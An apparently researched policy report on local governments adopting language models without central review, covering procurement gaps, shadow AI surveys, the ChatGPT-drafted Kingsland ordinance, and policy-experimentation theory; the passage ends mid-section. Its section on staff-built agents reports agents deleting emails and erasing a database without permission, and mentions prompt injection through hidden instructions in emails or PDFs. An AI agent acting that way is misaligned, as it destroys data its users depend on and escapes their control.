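# Oversight of language models that local agencies adopt on their own

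## What does it mean for language models to enter government from the bottom up?

Language models, such as ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek, are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarize and answer questions. Since 2023, and faster since early 2025, city offices, county departments and individual officials in China, the United States and the European Union have begun using them for public work, often before anyone above or outside the office had looked at the tool. Governments already have ways of catching bad technology, from security approval to the courts, but several of them start only when somebody buys a system or announces one. We need evidence to know whether they still work when nobody does either. When such a system fails, who notices first, how long does it take, and does anyone fix it?

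Massachusetts adopted an AI assistant centrally. In October 2025, the state was asking vendors for offers on an assistant for more than 40,000 executive-branch employees, as the Boston newsroom BINJ reported in *Massachusetts Government To Procure A Chat-Based AI Assistant* (2025). It launched one built on ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association. Government Technology's *Massachusetts Is Deploying an AI Assistant for Its Workforce* reports that officials judged the bids on security and privacy, usability, training, licensing and responsible AI practices. It also reports that the assistant may not decide who is eligible for a service, and that public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are banned on state-issued devices. The state's *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* adds that staff may not open a separate ChatGPT account with their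 work email, that the system logs basic activity, and that users must verify what it produces.

On December 23, 2025, Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, used a free ChatGPT account to rewrite another county's proposed rules for data centers as a city ordinance. The draft appeared in under a minute. Less than three months later, the council of this city of about 20,000 people passed the ordinance 3–0, and one member praised the work while admitting to not knowing who had done it. This account comes from Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), for which the reporter Steven Hsieh obtained 1,974 of Spell's chat sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. According to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), Kingsland has no documented AI policy, and nobody told the council about the chatbot before the vote. Spell told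 Hsieh that a human reviews every ordinance.

Massachusetts and Kingsland ended up with the same company's chatbot. Massachusetts's competitive purchase created a contract, a set of prohibited uses, a log and a contact person in each agency, while Kingsland had only one man's chat history. Buying a model competitively doesn't make it truthful, and Massachusetts officials acknowledge that theirs may get things wrong.

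### The basic terms

Language models enter government from the bottom up when local agencies, departments or individual staff start using them without an order or approval from a central authority. This seems to be more common than top-down adoption. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025. In the EU, 65% had used generative AI, the family of tools that includes language models, but only 19% said their organization had adopted AI. In the United States, the figures were 70% and 32%. Their explanation is that consumer tools let workers skip the purchasing process through which governments have traditionally acquired technology.

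I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the sample was unweighted and came from Prolific, an online panel whose members are probably more comfortable with software than the average clerk. That likely makes both personal use and the gap look larger than they are. But a different survey found results in the same direction.

*AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*, published by ICMA, the association of American city and county managers, describes a MissionSquare Research Institute poll of about 2,000 state and local government employees. More than half said AI use was their own team's preference, and about a third said their employer had told them to use it.

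Unapproved use, often called "shadow AI", means using an AI tool for work without the organization's authorization. According to Thomson Reuters, about 27% of government professionals admit to using such tools, compared with 34% of professionals across industries. Unapproved use overlaps with bottom-up adoption, but a department head who approves a chatbot for the staff has adopted it from the bottom up with authorization. Kingsland is harder to classify because Spell runs the city's administration and no policy forbade the account, so it is unclear whose permission he lacked.

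An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, so an agency can run it on its own servers. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives Meta's Llama, Mistral's models and DeepSeek as examples, and notes that developers lose control of such models once they release them. A local office that runs one can keep its documents in the building, which removes one common way of leaking them. But there may be no vendor to switch off a faulty system, and no license purchase that would let a superior notice the office is using one. Chinese local governments installed DeepSeek's models on their own servers in early 2025.

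A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a language model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to incentives. Most tests give credit for a right answer and none for admitting uncertainty, so a model scores better by guessing than by abstaining, like a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. The resulting errors read just like correct answers, so a hurried official can miss them.

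### Who stands above a local agency

In China, a local agency belongs to a single chain of authority that runs up through county, city and province to the State Council, the national cabinet. Article 110 of the constitution, in the translation held by CYRILLA, an online library of digital-rights law, makes each local government responsible to the administrative body one level up and places them all under the State Council's "unified leadership". But Article 3, in a copy archived by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, also provides for "giving full scope to the initiative and enthusiasm of the local authorities" under central leadership. A district that installs a model without being told to is therefore not obviously overstepping its authority, though its superiors can order it to stop. Local audit offices answer both to the audit office above them and to the government at their own level, which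 they also audit.

American governments do not form such a chain. Federal agencies answer to federal rules, each state runs its own administration, and cities act under powers that state law gives them. No federal office was responsible for approving Spell's account, and the Massachusetts ban on public chatbots covers state devices but not those of the state's cities and towns. Transformer describes the standards for government AI use as a patchwork of largely voluntary state guidelines, with none in most cities. So the "central" body is usually the IT, purchasing or legal office of the same government, if it has one. Higher governments still bind a city through ordinary law, as they did in Kingsland.

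The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, applies directly to town halls, but national authorities do much of the enforcement. Nobody in Brussels approves a town's chatbot, so the town has to do much of the checking itself. In *Uitvoeringsanalyse Digital Decade AI verordening* (2025), VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, tells its members to list their AI systems, sort them by risk, and stop using any prohibited ones before February 2, 2025. They must also work out whether they count as the provider of a system or only its user, and make sure staff understand the systems they work with.

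This report uses "central review" broadly to mean any check, before or during use, by a body above or outside the unit adopting the model. That body could be a county IT office vetting one department's chatbot or a ministry in Beijing.

### The checks, in the order an agency meets them

1. IT and security approval: a technical office decides whether the tool may run on government machines or handle government data.
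2. Purchasing rules: a buyer compares offers and writes conditions into a contract.
3. Risk assessment: someone sets down whom the system could harm, and how badly.
4. Inventory: the agency enters the system on a list of AI in use, called a register when the list is public and permanent.
5. Audit: an auditor examines whether the system followed the rules and was worth the money.
6. Press: reporters request records and try out public tools.
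7. Courts: a judge can overturn a decision, once somebody sues.
8. Elections: voters can remove the people responsible, if they ever hear of it.

Press, courts and elections offer much less independent scrutiny in China, where the Communist Party controls all of them.

The early checks depend on the agency starting them. A free account requires no purchase, and without a purchase there may be no occasion for a risk assessment. Some local governments have tried to close this gap. Chapel Hill, North Carolina, puts free AI services through the same approval as paid software, according to UNC School of Government's *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026). The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell staff to record their use on a form and keep a separate account for city work. Both cities still rely on employees to come forward, and in one survey that UNC School of Government cites,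 more than a third of American public servants were unsure whether their organization had a formal AI policy.

Colleagues who read a draft are the first safeguard, before any formal check, but their review is also inconsistent. ICMA reports that 28% of respondents in the MissionSquare poll said AI results were rarely or never reviewed.

Journalists can uncover uses of language models that no official list records, but their success depends heavily on luck and cooperation. Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments. Some refused, many were still searching when Transformer published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Only Spell handed over everything. An earlier round of requests in Washington state did better. According to the Online Journalism Awards' page on *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, it produced thousands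 of pages of logs in which local officials used ChatGPT for policy documents and even for responses to audit recommendations.

### Five kinds of failure

The easiest failure to picture is a chatbot, or an employee relying on one, giving a resident false information. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, misinformed business owners about the law. The resident sees the answer in these cases but may not know it is wrong. Using generative AI to answer the public is also fairly uncommon. Esnaashari and colleagues found that staff in every profession used it least for work directly with the public, and mostly for emails, reports and other paperwork.

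Plans and reports written with language models sometimes cite studies, laws or court cases that do not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models on academic references and found fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. Open-weight models averaged 41.3% and closed ones 42.3%, so an agency gains no obvious protection from choosing one type over the other. The models date from about 2025 and the task was academic writing, so the rates do not apply directly to a city report written today. Still, the range suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal, and an employee who uses whatever free chatbot is at hand has not chosen it for the accuracy of its references.

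Staff expose data when they paste internal material into an AI tool, even if the tool's output has no errors. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) describes a data leak that the Dutch city of Eindhoven reported after employees uploaded personal data to public AI tools. The Dutch data protection authority had already warned in August 2024 that it had received several breach reports about employees sharing personal data with chatbots (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Caution*, 2024).

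Systems can also be wasted or duplicated without any error by the model, as when an office sets up an assistant that nobody uses or that the neighboring office already has. Chinese officials use the term "digital formalism" for digital projects that are built for show, duplicated, or imposed on staff without real use. This doesn't wrong any resident in a way that would prompt a complaint, so someone has to compare offices or check usage figures to see the problem.

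A decision is unlawful if its content or the way officials reached it breaks a legal requirement. Kingsland's data center ordinance is an example. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the city had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires for a zoning decision. Cities failed to hold required hearings long before 2023, so the chatbot is not necessarily to blame. But officials who draft quickly with a chatbot can bypass the planner or lawyer who might have asked about the hearing.

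### Noticing a failure and fixing it

Detection means learning that a failure exists, and correction means stopping or repairing it. The two need to be timed separately, because a government can know about a problem for months without acting on it, or withdraw a system for an unrelated reason without ever learning what errors it made.

Kingsland's council adopted the ordinance on March 9, 2026. A landowner then sought to rezone some 700 acres for a development that could include data centers, and residents began demanding answers. By May 4, the city had published a notice in which the city manager apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight", according to News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The notice proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, which would have allowed time for consultation but left the ordinance still to be corrected. The council was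 due to vote on the suspension on May 11.

It is hard to establish even who or what first identified the failure. The city credits a staff review in its notice, while Wilkins describes angry residents. Neither brought the chatbot to public attention. That took Hsieh's records request and another six months, so different people revealed the legal fault and the chatbot's role in the text at different times.

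Data exposure, by contrast, tends to be detected quickly but is hard to correct fully. In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* reports that the uploads set off several automatic warnings. Such data-loss alerts can flag sensitive material as it leaves the network, but they cannot bring it back. According to a letter from Senator Grassley (2026) demanding answers, the Department of Homeland Security reviewed the possible harm, and the public learned of the episode from Politico on January 27, 2026. CISA said that its acting director had used the chatbot under a temporary exception to the agency's block, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT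 Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026). If so, requiring approval to use the chatbot did not prevent the upload.

The same alert would not have helped in Kingsland, because another county's proposed zoning rules are public and pasting them into a chatbot leaks nothing. A lawyer checking whether a hearing had been held could have caught the Kingsland fault without knowing that AI was involved, but could not have seen a contract leave a federal network. Logs are also of limited use. Massachusetts keeps them, but the *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* say that reviewers must go through legal and administrative processes and may look at them only when there is a need. The logs can therefore help establish what happened once somebody else has reported a problem.

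## How does a language model get into an agency without central review?

The early checks usually begin with paperwork, such as a purchase request, a draft contract or a ticket asking IT to install a program. If an office starts using a model without any of these, what an investigator can find later depends largely on how the office came to use it.

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of how this works in American cities in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. They interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, mostly from IT and innovation departments, and compared their answers with the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies. A formal tender, like the one Massachusetts ran, can be thorough. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past IT purchase in which ten evaluators each scored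 every vendor independently, then met to pick three for a live demonstration.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that AI most often reaches cities without a tender. Nineteen interviews can't really establish how often this happens, and the sample leans toward large cities that the researchers reached through personal contacts. But the interviews show how a tool avoids the tender, and decades-old purchasing rules have probably changed less since 2024 than chatbots have.

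### Staff open a public website

An employee opens a chatbot in a browser, logs in with a personal email address, pastes in some text and copies the answer into a work document. This use should go through IT and security approval, but the employee installs nothing and pays nothing, so the approval process doesn't start.

If the employee uses a chatbot on the office network, the network's log records a connection to the chatbot's site but usually not what the employee typed. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff about AI in British local government in the summer of 2025. One said a council's traffic to ChatGPT came from over a thousand users a month. Others said council staff were using it "secretly" and pasting in internal case notes, which the log would not have shown.

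When an employee uses a language model on a personal phone with its own data connection, the office has no log of it. The UNC School of Government points out that the conversation may then remain only in a browser's temporary files or a personal account that the government cannot easily reach. Kingsland's city manager used a model this way, and the public could read his chats only because he still had them and handed them over.

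Sometimes there is no specific rule for a check to enforce. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, searched for guidance on unapproved AI in American policing and found none from any state attorney general or state office responsible for criminal-justice data. The June 2026 version of the FBI's security policy for such data has no rule on generative AI either. Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, so an officer who pastes a case file into a free chatbot may well be breaking one, but officers have to work that out for themselves.

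### Trials and small purchases stay below the threshold

Many cities let employees spend up to a fixed amount at their own discretion with a government purchasing card. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that these thresholds are meant to sort purchases by risk, using price as the measure. Price is a reasonable measure of risk for vehicles and building work, but a poor one for language models, because a cheap subscription can expose as many files as an expensive one. One interviewee's city ran a generative AI pilot for $5.

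In another city, the IT director had little oversight of technology purchases below a five-figure limit and often learned of them only after the department had bought the tool. Free trials, donations and "piggyback" contracts, in which a city adopts an agreement that another government has already negotiated, can also avoid central review. Cities often don't reopen piggyback contracts to add conditions about AI. When a city gets a tool for free or buys it by card, it accepts the vendor's standard terms. EU purchasing law has a comparable gap, since public bodies have to advertise a contract across the Union only when it is worth more than a set amount.

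These purchases leave an invoice or a line on a card statement, but someone in accounts has to recognize the vendor's name as that of an AI company. A free trial may leave only a welcome email. Another city in the study avoids this gap by sending anything involving a vendor, including gifts, through a central review.

### Vendors add AI to software the agency already owns

Suppose a county bought an office suite in 2019 and reviewed it properly. Years later, the vendor adds a writing assistant in a routine update. Nobody repeats the review because the county has made no new purchase. The assistant may already be running by the time the IT department learns about it.

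Six of the 19 employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed described struggling to disable AI features in software their cities could not do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. But dropping a video-call service is much easier than replacing email or payroll software, and a city in the middle of a contract has little bargaining power.

Some local departments also work on state-run platforms that may have AI built in, so the local IT office may not control the settings. Heaton (2026) notes in *AI in Local Government* that embedded features blur the line between approved and unapproved use. An employee who clicks a new button in approved software has arguably done nothing wrong. The evidence that a feature was added is a changed setting, a release note or, if the vendor made one, a contract amendment.

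### An office runs an open-weight model on its own servers

Someone with administrator rights downloads the model's files, installs them on a server and gives colleagues a page on the internal network where they can type questions. The model should go through security approval and a risk assessment. But unless the office needed new hardware, there is no purchase to prompt a review, and the person who would normally report an unapproved installation may be the one who installed the model.

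Privacy is one good reason to run a model locally. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with a large Canadian child welfare agency, and ran it locally because the case notes were so sensitive. The tools could help workers track whether families were meeting agreed goals, but failed on cases that called for a social worker's judgment. Local hosting addressed the privacy problem but did not fix the accuracy problem. Because the project was research, it had approval from a university ethics board, but an office that installs the same model by itself has no such board.

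Once the model files are on the server, the network log shows no traffic to an outside AI company. The only traces are the download record, the files themselves and perhaps an invoice for a graphics card.

A purchasing ban doesn't prevent an agency from using a model it can get for free. In late July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). One stated concern, that the company's servers are in China, does not apply to a copy running on an agency's own computers. Because DeepSeek's models are mostly free, an agency that wants to comply has to search its computers as well as its contracts.

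### Contractors use models in the work they deliver

A city hires a firm to write a housing plan. The firm's analyst drafts half of it with a chatbot, and the city receives a PDF. The purchasing office did its job by comparing prices and qualifications and signing a contract, but it reviewed the firm without considering the model.

A contract clause requiring contractors to disclose their use of language models would help, as would having someone check the finished work. Without either, the agency may have no sign that a model was used until a reader looks up a reference, which is how consultants' reports with invented sources are discovered. The contractor's chat history might show whether a model was used, but the city usually has no access to it.

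Asking a supplier about its system doesn't always get an answer. Johnson and colleagues heard that vendors often left out basic facts about their systems unless a city asked, and that some refused even then, citing intellectual property. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of false information with the vendor. The DeepSeek order also covers outside products and services developed using the company's models, so federal agencies now depend on suppliers to know and disclose which models they used.

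### Staff build agents

An agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. It might sort an inbox, book appointments or update a database. An employee who has access to a model through any of the routes above can set up an agent in an afternoon.

An agency should decide what an AI agent may access before anyone connects it. This step is easy to skip when the agent uses an employee's login, because the systems it reaches treat it as an authorized user. They may record every action under the employee's name without showing that a machine took it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) proposes a detector for unapproved agents on the work computers themselves.

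An agent can act on a mistake before anyone notices it, unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes have no effect until someone uses its output. The UNC School of Government describes two cases from 2026, in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of a Meta employee's emails without permission and a coding agent erased a company's main database and its backups in less than nine seconds. Neither happened in a government office. Heaton describes another danger, in which someone hides instructions in an email or PDF and the assistant follows them. An agent handling a town clerk's inbox would be exposed to this because anyone can email a town hall.

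### What each route leaves behind

| Route | Check that should apply | Why it often does not start | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | IT and security approval | Staff install nothing and pay nothing | Network log on office systems; nothing there if staff use their own phone and connection |
| Free trial or small purchase | Purchasing review, IT approval | The price is below the threshold, or zero | Invoice or card statement; for a trial, perhaps a sign-up email |
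| AI feature in existing software | Fresh risk assessment | The agency approved the product before the feature existed | Changed setting, release note, sometimes a contract change |
| Open-weight model on a local server | Security approval, risk assessment | The files are free and the installer may be the IT office | Download record, files on the server, perhaps a hardware invoice |
| Contractor's work | Disclosure clause, check of the delivered work | The agency reviews the firm and not its tools | Often nothing |
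| Agent built by staff | Approval of the agent's access and permissions | The agent works through an employee's login | Action logs, possibly under the employee's name |

### Counting use

The traces these routes leave also limit how well anyone can measure language model use. Researchers and governments have four main methods, and each misses at least one route.

Surveys capture the widest range of AI use, because employees can report what they do on their own phones. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) gives the full results of the MissionSquare poll. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,000 state and local employees online from January 3 to 6, 2025, and weighted the answers to match the workforce. Of those surveyed, 57% worked for local governments and 43% for states. Morning Consult asked them how often they used AI and for what, whose idea it was, whether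 they had training, who reviewed the results, and whether they feared for their jobs.

Of those surveyed, 46% said they used AI tools in their work. The reason was team preference for 56% and an employer mandate for 34%, while 11% were unsure. These answers are weak evidence of whether teams had permission, because a team that likes its approved assistant and a team that hides ChatGPT from IT would both answer "preference". In response to a separate question, 35% said their departments had a policy prohibiting or limiting some AI tools, and 15% did not know whether theirs had one.

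Over half of the respondents worked in education, most of them in schools, so the averages reflect teachers at least as much as city planners. Some of the work was closer to Kingsland's. Writing was the most common use, at 25%, and 12% of respondents said AI was helping to develop policies, ordinances or programs.

In the poll, 54% said they did not use AI in their work, but only 39% chose "never" when asked how often they interacted with AI tools at work. Some people probably don't count using a feature inside their email program as using AI. If so, even honest and careful respondents will underreport the AI that arrives through software updates. Staff also can't report how a contractor used AI.

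Other surveys found very different rates of AI use. In a Hoover Institution survey of more than a thousand American civil servants, one in four used generative AI for work, compared with 70% in Esnaashari and colleagues' online panel. Gallup's figure was 43% in late 2025, up from 17% in mid-2023, according to Smart Cities Dive, but it counts anyone who used AI at least a few times a year. WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026) reports that 65% of the Wisconsin city and village leaders who answered a 2026 survey used AI occasionally or frequently. The places where leaders used it had about 7,400 residents on average, compared with about 2,300 where they rarely or never did. These surveys asked different people different questions, so only the large increase between Gallup's two figures is evidence of growth.

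An inventory gives more detail about each system, including its purpose and the office responsible. US federal agencies compile inventories, and some cities have started to. But an inventory can include only the tools that somebody knows about. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, an employee believed the city had never bought anything involving AI, but coworkers said it had. The UNC School of Government suggests asking staff directly about personal accounts, the information they enter and any AI agents that can act on government systems. This would uncover more use if people who broke a rule are willing to say so.

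Network logs don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. They can show that a thousand people visited a chatbot, but a visit to plan a holiday looks much like a visit to summarize a child's case file. They don't capture use on private phones with outside connections, or anything contractors do. They may also miss features embedded in other software, because the traffic from those features can look like that software's ordinary traffic.

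Tender notices are public and carry dates and prices, so outsiders can count them without anyone's cooperation. They cover only purchases large enough to advertise, which leaves out nearly everything described above. They can also overstate use, since an agency may buy a system that nobody uses. Lyu and colleagues cite contract data in which Microsoft accounts for over £1 billion since 2018. Such data help in judging one supplier's market power, but they don't show how many of a council's social workers use a chatbot.

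Nobody has a reliable total for how much these tools are used, so nobody can calculate how often they fail. A city that reports three incidents may have worse tools than a city that reports none, or it may be better at detecting incidents. The best available approach is probably to compare different methods of measuring use within one agency. If a survey finds heavy use and the inventory is nearly empty, the inventory is probably missing many of the tools in use.

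### The case for light review

Requiring a full tender for every model would be a mistake, partly because of speed. Thomson Reuters observes that government approval often takes a long time, while free tools are available immediately. An official who has to summarize forty pages by Thursday will not wait for a committee. Review also takes staff, and the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had few people who could do it.

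Local staff also know things that a central office does not. Casework led the Canadian child welfare agency to ask why some families stayed in the system longer than necessary. Central purchasing can be slow to meet such needs. A participant told Lyu and colleagues that councils were "at the mercy of vendors" when they asked for changes to their software.

Bans may also lead staff to hide their use of AI. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Where organizations provided poor access to approved tools and support, 64% of enthusiastic AI users relied on personal logins and 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing. These figures cover only enthusiasts, and poor access is not the same as a ban. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the study. In these organizations, 33% of people who used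 AI privately never used it at work. Poor access seems to have kept some people from using AI at work and led others to use their personal accounts.

Surveys of workers in general have found similar results. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% avoided revealing when they had used it. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned tools. These results show that many people disobey bans, but not how many would have used the tools without one. Measuring that would require comparing similar offices before and after a ban. A ban probably reduces total use but makes the remaining use harder to see, which may do more harm than good if that use includes the riskiest work.

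A more basic problem with written rules is that staff may not have heard of them. In a survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, only 25% of EU respondents knew of the AI Act, and across all regions more than half said there was too little guidance.

Public First recommends "safe harbour" rules, which would explicitly allow routine uses such as writing and summarizing and specify when staff need further approval. This would give honest employees a reason to be open about their use. But Kingsland's ordinance also began as routine writing, so a rule based on the type of activity would have let it through, just as a price threshold did. It would be better to base the rule on how the text will be used, because staff can use the same chatbot to draft an email or a law that binds residents.

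Three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free tools as well as purchases. Staff fill in a form or open a ticket, and a specialist decides how closely to look. One reviewer described telling colleagues with a low-risk request that they would be on their way the next day. This seems about as light as a review can be while still leaving a record, but it requires staff to come forward and a reviewer with the power to refuse. In some cities the reviewers lacked that power, and purchases went ahead even when vendors fell short of the city's standards. In another city, where the council had made the review mandatory, the IT director turned a product down when the vendor called basic performance figures proprietary.

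## What does research on policy experiments say about letting local agencies go first?

Light review makes the most sense if later agencies learn from earlier ones. For example, if one county finds that its chatbot invents court cases, the next county can avoid the mistake. Political scientists and economists have studied this kind of learning for decades as "policy experimentation", mostly in taxes, land and welfare. Their separate theories about China, the United States and the European Union differ mainly on who chooses the experiments and what leads anyone to learn from them.

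### China: trials under central control

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls the Chinese method "experimentation under hierarchy". According to *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021), a promising local idea typically reaches the central government within a year or two. A ministry then publishes guidelines and either assigns trial sites or asks for volunteers, and each site draws up its own plan in response. If the trials go well, sometimes over several waves, the ministry presents a few sites as models and then makes the policy national. The Communist Party used this method as early as the land reform of the 1940s, because the policy was too complicated to carry out everywhere at once.

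Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, defends the untidiness of this process on the grounds that nobody yet knows enough to write a coherent plan before acting. His main example is the reform of China's state-owned industry. By the mid-1980s Chinese leaders knew that they had to change enterprises, bureaucracies and welfare together, but their trials of such packages stalled early. The trials still taught officials what reform would cost and where it was risky, and leaders used that knowledge when outside shocks such as the Asian financial crisis forced them to act. A failed trial can therefore be useful, but the learning was slow, and debts piled up through the 1990s while it went on. If a chatbot wrongly tells a family that they can't claim a benefit, they can't wait a decade for officials to learn from the mistake.

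Heilmann also thinks that tinkering is not enough by itself, because senior officials decide whether to protect or stop a local innovator and which ideas spread. Local officials can justify an unapproved experiment by saying they are looking for ways to meet priorities that leaders have set out in speeches and plans. A district that installed DeepSeek in early 2025 could probably have made that argument.

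Other researchers think this account gives the center too much credit. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, for example, points to reforms that farmers, entrepreneurs and low-level officials began without Beijing's endorsement, and sometimes against its explicit prohibitions. The disagreement matters for oversight because the center is watching when a trial it runs goes wrong, but it may never hear about failed local ideas if it adopts only those that have already succeeded.

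The answer may also depend on the period. Luo, Wang and Yang, in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million documents and found that local officials were long crucial to creating and spreading policies, but that policymaking became much more centralized after 2013. They estimate that the economic costs of this shift have significantly outweighed its benefits, even though competition among local officials also distorts which policies spread. Centralization has not necessarily reduced the number of experiments. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, which follows two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment, describes how pressure from the top has made experimenting an obligation. Officials who have to experiment need something to show for it, whether or not their staff have any use for it, which can easily lead to digital formalism.

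### The United States: states as laboratories

In 1925 Oklahoma made it an offense to sell ice without a license and let a commission refuse licenses where existing plants already met the need. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule in 1932, and Justice Louis Brandeis dissented (*Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories*, 1932). Writing during the Depression, he granted that the objections to limiting competition were grave and that nobody knew whether it would work, but he saw this uncertainty as a reason to let a state try it. He wrote that one brave state could "serve as a laboratory" if its citizens wanted it to, and could do so "without risk to the rest of the country".

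Kingsland's ordinance meets neither of Brandeis's conditions very well. Oklahoma's legislature passed the ice law openly, after the commission had pressed for it for years, but Kingsland's citizens did not choose their experiment, since even the council that voted did not know about the chatbot. The risk is also harder to contain. A bad ice law would affect only Oklahoma, but thousands of offices use the same few language models, so a flaw that one town misses is probably present in many others.

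Economists object instead that states may not experiment at all. A governor who tries a new policy risks embarrassment before the next election, and if it works, neighboring states can copy it without taking the same risk. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, pioneered the formal analysis of this problem. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, credit her with showing how free-riding weakens the incentive for politicians seeking reelection to experiment.

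Callander and Harstad's own model has two districts, A and B. Each has a preferred version of some policy, such as a more or less market-friendly health reform, and *h* is the distance between their preferences. The game runs in three steps:

1. Each district picks the version it will work on.
2. Each decides whether to pay a cost *k* to experiment with that version. The experiment succeeds with probability *p*, and success raises the value of the version by 1.
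3. Each sees both results and adopts either its own version or its neighbor's. The farther the adopted version lies from a district's preference, the more the district loses.

To illustrate free-riding, suppose the two districts want the same thing, with *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.3. If A were alone, it would experiment, because the expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.3. If B is already experimenting, A's experiment helps A only when it succeeds and B's fails, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25. That is less than the cost, so A waits for B's result. But A's experiment would have been worth 0.5 to the two districts together, because B could have copied a success too. This kind of free-riding occurs whenever *k* lies between *p*(1 − *p*) and twice that amount.

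Ideally, each district would test a version somewhat closer to the other's preference than its own, so that a success would be easy to copy. If a district's loss grows with the square of a version's distance from its preference, the ideal move is *p*(1 − *p*)*h*, or a quarter of the gap between the two preferences when *p* is 0.5. Surprisingly, districts that are moderately alike, left to themselves, each pick a version farther from their neighbor than they would like, to make copying unattractive and force the neighbor to run its own experiment. Both would do better if they could agree to test the versions they prefer.

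A central government can help even if it clumsily imposes one version on both districts. If the districts expect this, they compete beforehand to have their own version chosen. Callander and Harstad show that this competition can increase experimentation and bring the versions closer together, although forcing a district to adopt its neighbor's version is wasteful. They fault Brandeis for overlooking free-riding, because a state's experiment may pose no risk to the rest of the country without benefiting it.

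Free-riding has not stopped agencies from using chatbots, which cost almost nothing to try. Finding out whether they work is more expensive, because someone has to sample the answers, time the work and report errors to other offices, which get most of the benefit. Callander and Harstad do not claim that their model of trying policies also applies to evaluating them. If it does, it predicts heavy use and very little evaluation, which seems to match what is happening.

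*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) compares centralized and decentralized policymaking in a model where local governments ignore what others could learn from them. Centralization produces more innovation when local governments are numerous or much alike, while decentralization may do better when there are several different policies to try. American towns are numerous and do much the same paperwork, which favors paying for the testing of common tools centrally. But towns might use language models for many different things, which favors letting them look for uses themselves over having a central body choose everyone's tools.

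### The European Union: discretion in exchange for reports

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed their theory of experimentalist governance largely from the EU. In it, European and national bodies first agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress. National and local bodies then choose how to pursue those goals. In return for that freedom, they regularly report their results and defend them to peers who tried something else. Everyone then revises the goals, measures and rules based on these reviews, and the cycle repeats.

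This approach requires less judgment from the central government than Heilmann's scheme, because no ministry has to choose the best local policy. It also deals with free-riding directly, by requiring agencies to share information in return for discretion. *Experimentalist Governance with Interactive Central–Local Relations* finds a similar approach in China and uses it to study regional trials in social welfare, so the theory is not limited to the European Union. Its weakness is that peers can question only what an agency reports. They can do nothing about a chatbot that a town hall doesn't mention, or doesn't know its staff are using.

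### Why successful trials can mislead

All these theories depend on somebody reading the results correctly. Wang and Yang's study is the best evidence on whether a central government does. They used a Peking University database to collect nearly every central and local government document from 1980 to 2020 that contained the Chinese terms for "experimentation points" or "experimental zones". They sorted the resulting 19,812 documents into 633 experiments initiated by 98 central ministries and commissions. The experiments lasted 2.25 years on average.

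About 54% of the experiments became national policies. Ministries usually stopped extending the others instead of canceling them, so the documents often do not show why a policy failed or what happened to it in the places that had already adopted it. It seems to have been normal, well before language models arrived, for ministries to detect a problem without announcing a correction.

#### Choosing sites

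Positive selection means choosing trial sites where a policy is likelier to succeed than elsewhere, which makes the trial look too good. Wang and Yang measured it mainly by wealth. For each experiment, they took output per person in the year before the trial and compared the places that took part with those that did not. They compared counties and cities only with others in the same province, and only in provinces that joined the trial. The result is a t-statistic:

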